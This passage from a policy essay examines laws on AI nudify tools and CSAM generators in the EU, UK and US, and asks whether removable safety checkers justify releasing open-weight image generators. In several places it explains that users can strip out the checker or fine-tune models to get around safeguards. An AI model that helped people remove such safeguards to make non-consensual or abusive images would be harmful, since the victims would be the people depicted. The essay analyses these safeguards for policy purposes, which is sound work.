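The same article reports that nine of the ten leading undressing websites were still online on the afternoon of 2 December. The tenth, which was governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down. Together, the ten had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation did the research for Green members of the European Parliament, who want faster enforcement. The first day is very early to judge a law, although the sites' operators had known the final text since July.

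These websites are also the easiest cases, because making such pictures is their purpose and nobody has to argue about technical modifications. Authorities that haven't yet dealt with them are unlikely to start with a well-known developer whose model comes with a filter.

The Commission has started with the companies that lead people to these tools. On the first day, it used another law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they limit the spread of undressing apps. It didn't announce a similar request to Hugging Face or any other site that distributes models. Removing an app from a store could stop a teenager from finding it, but wouldn't affect someone who already has a generator on their own computer.

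### Britain: the tool, the picture and the test

British law goes further than the EU ban by covering what people do at home. Since February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. Making a photorealistic indecent image of a child has been illegal for much longer, whatever the software.

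The government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill in February 2025, and it was still before Parliament in early 2026. As it stood then, the bill would add an offence of making, possessing or supplying a program or electronic file made or adapted to create CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. In December 2025 the government also promised to ban the creation and supply of nudification tools.

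The CSAM offence depends on what someone made or adapted the file to do. A general image generator wouldn't qualify just because its checker was missing, but a variant fine-tuned on abuse images would, even on a private hard drive. Because the wording includes electronic files, a defendant couldn't argue that weights are only a component. The police would still have to find the file, but they wouldn't need to prove that anyone had used it, because possessing it would itself be a crime.

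In Britain, as elsewhere, a developer may commit a crime by testing whether its model can make CSAM, which is why Creţu and colleagues had to use a harmless stand-in. In November 2025, the government proposed an amendment to the bill that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests, under conditions set by ministers.

The EU's approach is less direct. According to recital 13, the ban on CSAM systems should not prevent legitimate testing where national law provides a defence for it. A developer in a country without such a defence might have to show that its safeguards work without being allowed to test them directly.

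### The United States: publication first

The main federal law on NCII, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for publishing images of adults and three for images of minors. Since 19 May 2026, social networks and similar platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

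The Act doesn't require image generators to have filters, and it doesn't punish someone who makes an image of an adult and keeps it private. Its removal rule doesn't cover generators either, because a file of weights is not an intimate image. A separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims sue the people who make or share such images.

Federal law on CSAM is much older and covers production and possession, including of images altered to show an identifiable child in sexually explicit conduct. Images of children who don't exist are harder to prosecute, because the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on them in 2002 as a violation of free speech. Prosecutors can still use a law against obscene images of children, but an earlier Supreme Court decision protects private possession of obscene material at home.

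Those decisions have already affected a case about an open-weight generator. Federal prosecutors accused a Wisconsin man of using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children and sending some to a 15-year-old boy. None of the charges depended on whether he had left the safety checker on. In February 2025, a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, because the man had them in his own home, but let the charges of producing and sending them go ahead. The government appealed the dismissal.

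## What is a removable checker still good for, and does it justify open release?

None of these laws requires private users to keep a safety checker running, so on a home computer it protects only people who want it or never get round to removing it. That could still be most users, since most people presumably don't want to make abusive pictures. App makers and researchers can use the checker too, but its usefulness doesn't necessarily make it wise to release the generator.

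### Sparing people unwanted pictures

There seem to be no published figures on how often a checker spares an image generator's users an unwanted picture. The nearest evidence comes from Instagram, which uses a classifier on the user's own device to blur direct-message images that appear to contain nudity. Instagram's owner, Meta, planned to turn the feature on by default for under-18s and encourage adults to turn it on, according to Reuters' *Meta to blur Instagram messages containing nudity* (2024). Meta's *Expanding Teen Account Protections and Child Safety Features* (2025) reports that 99% of people had kept the feature on, and that over 40% of the blurred images stayed blurred in June 2025.

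The 40% figure is more informative than the 99% figure. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to turn the feature off, according to Meta's guide for families, and many other people probably never look at the setting. But each blurred image gives the recipient a choice, and recipients left more than 40% of these images blurred.

Research is less encouraging than Instagram's figures. In *To look or not to look* (2024), Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi showed people a series of pictures with the unpleasant ones behind warning screens. Most participants uncovered the first screened picture they came to, and many kept going. People with conditions such as depression were no more likely to leave the screens in place. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. Nearly 90% of those who saw a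 trigger warning viewed the content anyway, mostly out of curiosity. A nude picture from a stranger may be less tempting than a picture in an experiment, which could explain part of the difference.

The design of the warning may also matter. People interviewed for *Understanding the Perceptions of Trigger Warning and Content Warning* (2025) said that visual warnings helped them avoid sensitive content, but that recognisable shapes behind a blur could make them want to see more. The Stable Diffusion checker avoids that problem by showing a plain black square, but it gives users no way to reveal an individual picture. If it blocks a harmless picture, the user can try again or run the generator without the checker, which also removes protection from later pictures. A button to reveal one picture would probably suit these users better, and it would give abusive users nothing new because they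 can already remove the checker.

### Defaults and friction

British broadband companies provide some evidence on how many people keep a filter they could switch off. In 2015, Sky emailed existing customers to ask whether they wanted its family filter, and switched it on for those who didn't reply. These customers could turn it off the first time it blocked a site. Sky (2015) reported that 62% of the customers it contacted now used parental controls, compared with 5% to 10% at companies that only asked.

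Ofcom's figures, reported in the BBC's *Porn filters not widely used in UK says Ofcom*, show a smaller but still large gap. Between 30% and 40% of Sky's customers used filters, compared with 14% at TalkTalk, 12% at Virgin Media and 6% at BT. This wasn't a controlled experiment, so the companies' customers may have differed in other ways, but the default is the most likely explanation for most of the gap.

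Broadband filters are only loosely comparable to safety checkers in image generators, because a parent who keeps a filter is usually restricting a child, whereas someone running a generator locally restricts only themselves. The default also depends on the software. Stable Diffusion's own code turned the checker on, but a program that loads the same weights without a checker leaves images unfiltered by default. The people who write popular image programs may therefore have as much influence over careless users as the generator's developer does.

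A filter can also make someone stop and think. Instagram warns people who are about to forward a suspected nude, and Meta reported that in May 2025 people who saw the warning decided against forwarding about 45% of the time. Some would have changed their minds anyway, and Meta gave no comparison group to show how many. Still, forwarding someone's nude picture is fairly close to making a fake one, and a teenager acting on impulse might also stop at a warning. The Stable Diffusion checker is poorly suited to this because its message suggests trying again with a different prompt.

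Kamachee and colleagues make a broader case for friction. They cite research that found removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined people could still find free copies. They think friction may work particularly well against NCII because many of the people who make it are minors. But making material harder to find is a bigger obstacle than adding a filter the user can leave out, so the piracy research is better evidence for safeguards in the weights and for moderation on sites that share models.

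Britain is planning a default that would be much harder to remove. The UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (September 2026) announces legislation to require nudity filters on devices. Only adults who pass an age check would be able to take, view or send nude images. The filter would also cover third-party apps, so it might block a nude that a teenager made with a generator on a phone, even if the generator had no checker. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that many image generators can run on an iPhone. Apple and Google can build in such a filter because they control the phones' operating systems, whereas the developer of an open-weight generator doesn't control the computers that run it.

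### Apps and outside testers

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes filters as trivial for users to disable but still "very valuable to release alongside open-weight models." For example, a small company making a picture app for schools may have neither the money nor the legal right to collect the images needed to train a filter. If the generator comes with a filter, the company can start with that one.

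The few popular Hugging Face Spaces with an output filter mostly used the old Stable Diffusion checker, which suggests that app makers who use a filter tend to use the one already there. A developer that included a better filter could therefore improve many apps at once.

But including a filter can also lead the developer of an open model and the people who build on it to each think that the other has dealt with safety. Kapoor and colleagues note that there are no settled norms for dividing responsibility between the two. They recommend that developers state which precautions they have taken and which they expect others to take.

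Researchers benefit from a downloadable checker because they can run thousands of pictures through it and record the exact score for each. A hosted filter usually shows only whether a request went through, and the provider may change it halfway through a study. Researchers found the odd results with pictures of Donald Trump because they had their own copy of the checker.

A company can provide these benefits without releasing a generator. Google published ShieldGemma 2 but runs Nano Banana on its own servers, and Hugging Face released its prompt filter as a separate file. The benefits are therefore a reason to release the checker, but releasing the generator has to be justified by what people gain from the generator itself.

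### What people gain from an open generator

Privacy is probably the clearest benefit of open release. A clinic can edit patients' photographs on its own computers without sending them to another company. Open release also helps competition, because a start-up can build on a published model instead of paying to train its own.

Researchers need the weights for much of their work. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the concept-erasure experiments on one of its hosted generators, because the experiments require changing the model's parameters. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire hosted models, which makes it impossible to repeat earlier studies. Anyone with a copy of Stable Diffusion from 2022 can still test it. Outsiders can also inspect an open model for bias, although they often need the training data to find its source.

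Open weights also let more people decide what a generator may draw. A hosted service usually applies its provider's rules to everyone, while an artist with a local copy can make nudes or gore that the provider would refuse. This freedom depends partly on being able to remove the checker. A permanent checker would stop some abuse but also take this choice away from artists.

A company can release a model in stages or give access only to vetted researchers, rather than keeping it on its own servers or releasing it to everyone at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends considering these options. Its example is GLM-5.3, a language model from Z.AI, a Chinese company that helped write the framework. Security partners tested the model first, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Vetted access preserves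 much of the benefit for research but does little for an artist or a clinic that needs a local copy.

### Marginal risk

Defenders of open release often argue from marginal risk, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do. Suppose an existing open-weight generator fulfils 60 of 100 abusive requests, and a new one fulfils 6. Someone who wants abusive pictures can already use the old generator, so keeping the new one private would prevent very little. Releasing it might even reduce harm if casual users switched to it.

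Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a method with six steps. The analyst:

1. identifies the threat and who might carry it out;
2. describes the risk that exists without open models;
3. describes the existing defences;
4. looks for evidence of added risk;
5. considers how easily society could defend against it;
6. states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two harms. For software that searches for security flaws, they found little added risk, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. For NCII, they concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" and that defending against it seemed hard. People had long made fake nudes with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open-weight generators let people without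 editing skills make sexual images of a particular person, and users could easily get around the safeguards.

That was in early 2024, and they compared open generators with the tools that came before them. A developer using the same method today can compare its model with the generators already on Hugging Face, some of which have few safeguards. The new model may then seem to add almost no harm, partly because earlier releases did so much.

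Small increases in harm can also add up. If each of ten releases raises the total harm by 5%, the total ends up 63% higher (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), though every developer could truthfully report a small increase. Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), warn that releases that each look acceptable can together create a substantial risk. A developer could guard against this by comparing its model with those available at a fixed date, such as the end of 2022, as well as with its current rivals.

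A model can also have a lower violation rate than another and still produce a greater number of convincing fakes. Hugging Face links the growing concern about NCII to editing models that preserve a person's identity while making realistic changes to a photograph. Suppose an old model fulfils 40 of 100 abusive requests, but only 4 of the results look convincingly like the person in the photograph. A new model fulfils only 10, but 8 are convincing. Cinder's tests of FLUX.2 partly allowed for this, because the labellers considered whether the person was still identifiable, but the published results don't show how realistic the pictures were.

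Developers should still consider marginal risk, because banning a well-safeguarded model would achieve little if a poorly safeguarded rival stayed online. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than before when it assessed its open-weight gpt-oss language models, because it has few ways to intervene after release. But a model that is safer than a poorly safeguarded rival may still be easy to abuse.

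### Should developers ignore the checker?

Critics of open release argue that a developer who knows users can remove the checker should assess the model without it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues leave output filters off their list of safeguards specific to open-weight models, partly because users can easily disable them.

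Tse and colleagues go further and recommend assessing what a well-resourced user could get out of the weights, even if most users lack the skills to do the same. They write about the most capable general-purpose models, but their reasoning also applies to image generators, since ordinary users can download a copy that someone else has altered. Developers seldom report such tests. Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of testing after harmful fine-tuning in the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video generators.

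The critics are right about people who want abusive pictures. But if their rule applied to everyone, a company would get no credit for including a good checker, even if thousands of app makers used it. Companies can avoid this by reporting results both with and without the checker.

Developers reply that they don't rely on the checker alone. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that nothing will prevent all misuse, but argues that several layers of protection can prevent widespread misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares this approach to controlling infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail sometimes, but together they can prevent many infections.

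Layered safeguards work best when one person's decision can't remove several layers at once. Suppose safeguards in the weights stop half of abusive requests, and a prompt filter and an output filter each stop 80% of what reaches them. Of 1,000 requests, 500 get past the weights, 100 get past the prompt filter, and 20 produce a picture that the user sees. If someone runs the generator without either filter, that number rises from 20 to 500. The remaining protection comes from the weights and from sites that remove models altered for abuse.

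Black Forest Labs expects moderation on Hugging Face and Civitai to help limit altered models, but that moderation has been unreliable. In July 2025, the publication Transformer found a model made to generate sexual images of an actress, using a likeness that looked teenage, that had been on Hugging Face for almost five months. Even after journalists reported such models, Hugging Face hadn't banned the accounts that uploaded many of them.

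The developers' argument is still reasonable for casual abuse. If many of the people who make NCII are teenagers acting on impulse, a model that refuses plain requests could prevent a good deal of harm even if it stopped no experts. But the safeguards in the weights would prevent most of that harm, rather than the removable checker.

### A test for safety claims

Readers can better judge a developer's claim if they know what kind of user the developer assumed, whether testers tried the generator without its checker, and whether the developer published the failures.

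Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found that developers testing for weapons and cyberattack risks routinely leave the assumed attacker vague or unstated. Zhang recommends describing the attacker before testing begins, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. For image generators, the assumed user determines which test is relevant.

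| Assumed user | Relevant test |
|---|---|
| Wants the filter | The generator with its checker on, including how many harmless pictures it blocks |
| Never changes the settings | The same test, plus a measurement of how many people keep the checker on |
| Leaves the checker out | The generator alone, with plain and disguised requests and repeated attempts |
| Retrains the model or downloads a retrained copy | The generator after further training |

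The stated aim of Stable Diffusion's checker was to limit users' exposure to explicit content. It was a reasonable tool for users who wanted the filter, but there was no evidence that it would stop someone who wanted to make NCII.

Stable Diffusion does badly on the other two questions. According to Kamachee and colleagues, Stability AI didn't publicly report any adversarial testing for sexual content or NCII. The researchers-only stage of the release would have been a good time for it, and OpenAI had already reported outside adversarial testing of DALL-E 2 that spring. The checker's concepts were hidden and no error rates were published, so app makers had little basis for judging it.

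FLUX.2 does much better. As Black Forest Labs describes them, the requests Cinder tried were those of someone who actively wants a prohibited picture but doesn't alter the model. The results give little evidence of how FLUX.2 would perform against someone who retrains it or downloads a retrained copy, a limit the company acknowledges.

The main tests probably ran without filters, since Black Forest Labs reports the effect of moderation separately, from later tests. It would be better for the company to say so outright, because the unfiltered results are the ones that apply to users who leave the filters out.

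FLUX.2 partly meets the standard of publishing failures. Its published violation rates are relative, so they support a claim about marginal risk but not one about how safe the model is in itself. The company could fix this by publishing the absolute rates with and without filters, and by adding a test after further training. It could do both without publishing the prompts that produced violations.

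A company that publishes more gives critics more to work with than one that publishes nothing. When Kamachee and colleagues asked the developers of the ten video generators for more information about their safeguards, only one replied, and only briefly. Anyone who compares these companies should count missing results against a developer, because otherwise the safest choice for a company's reputation is to test very little and publish none of the results.
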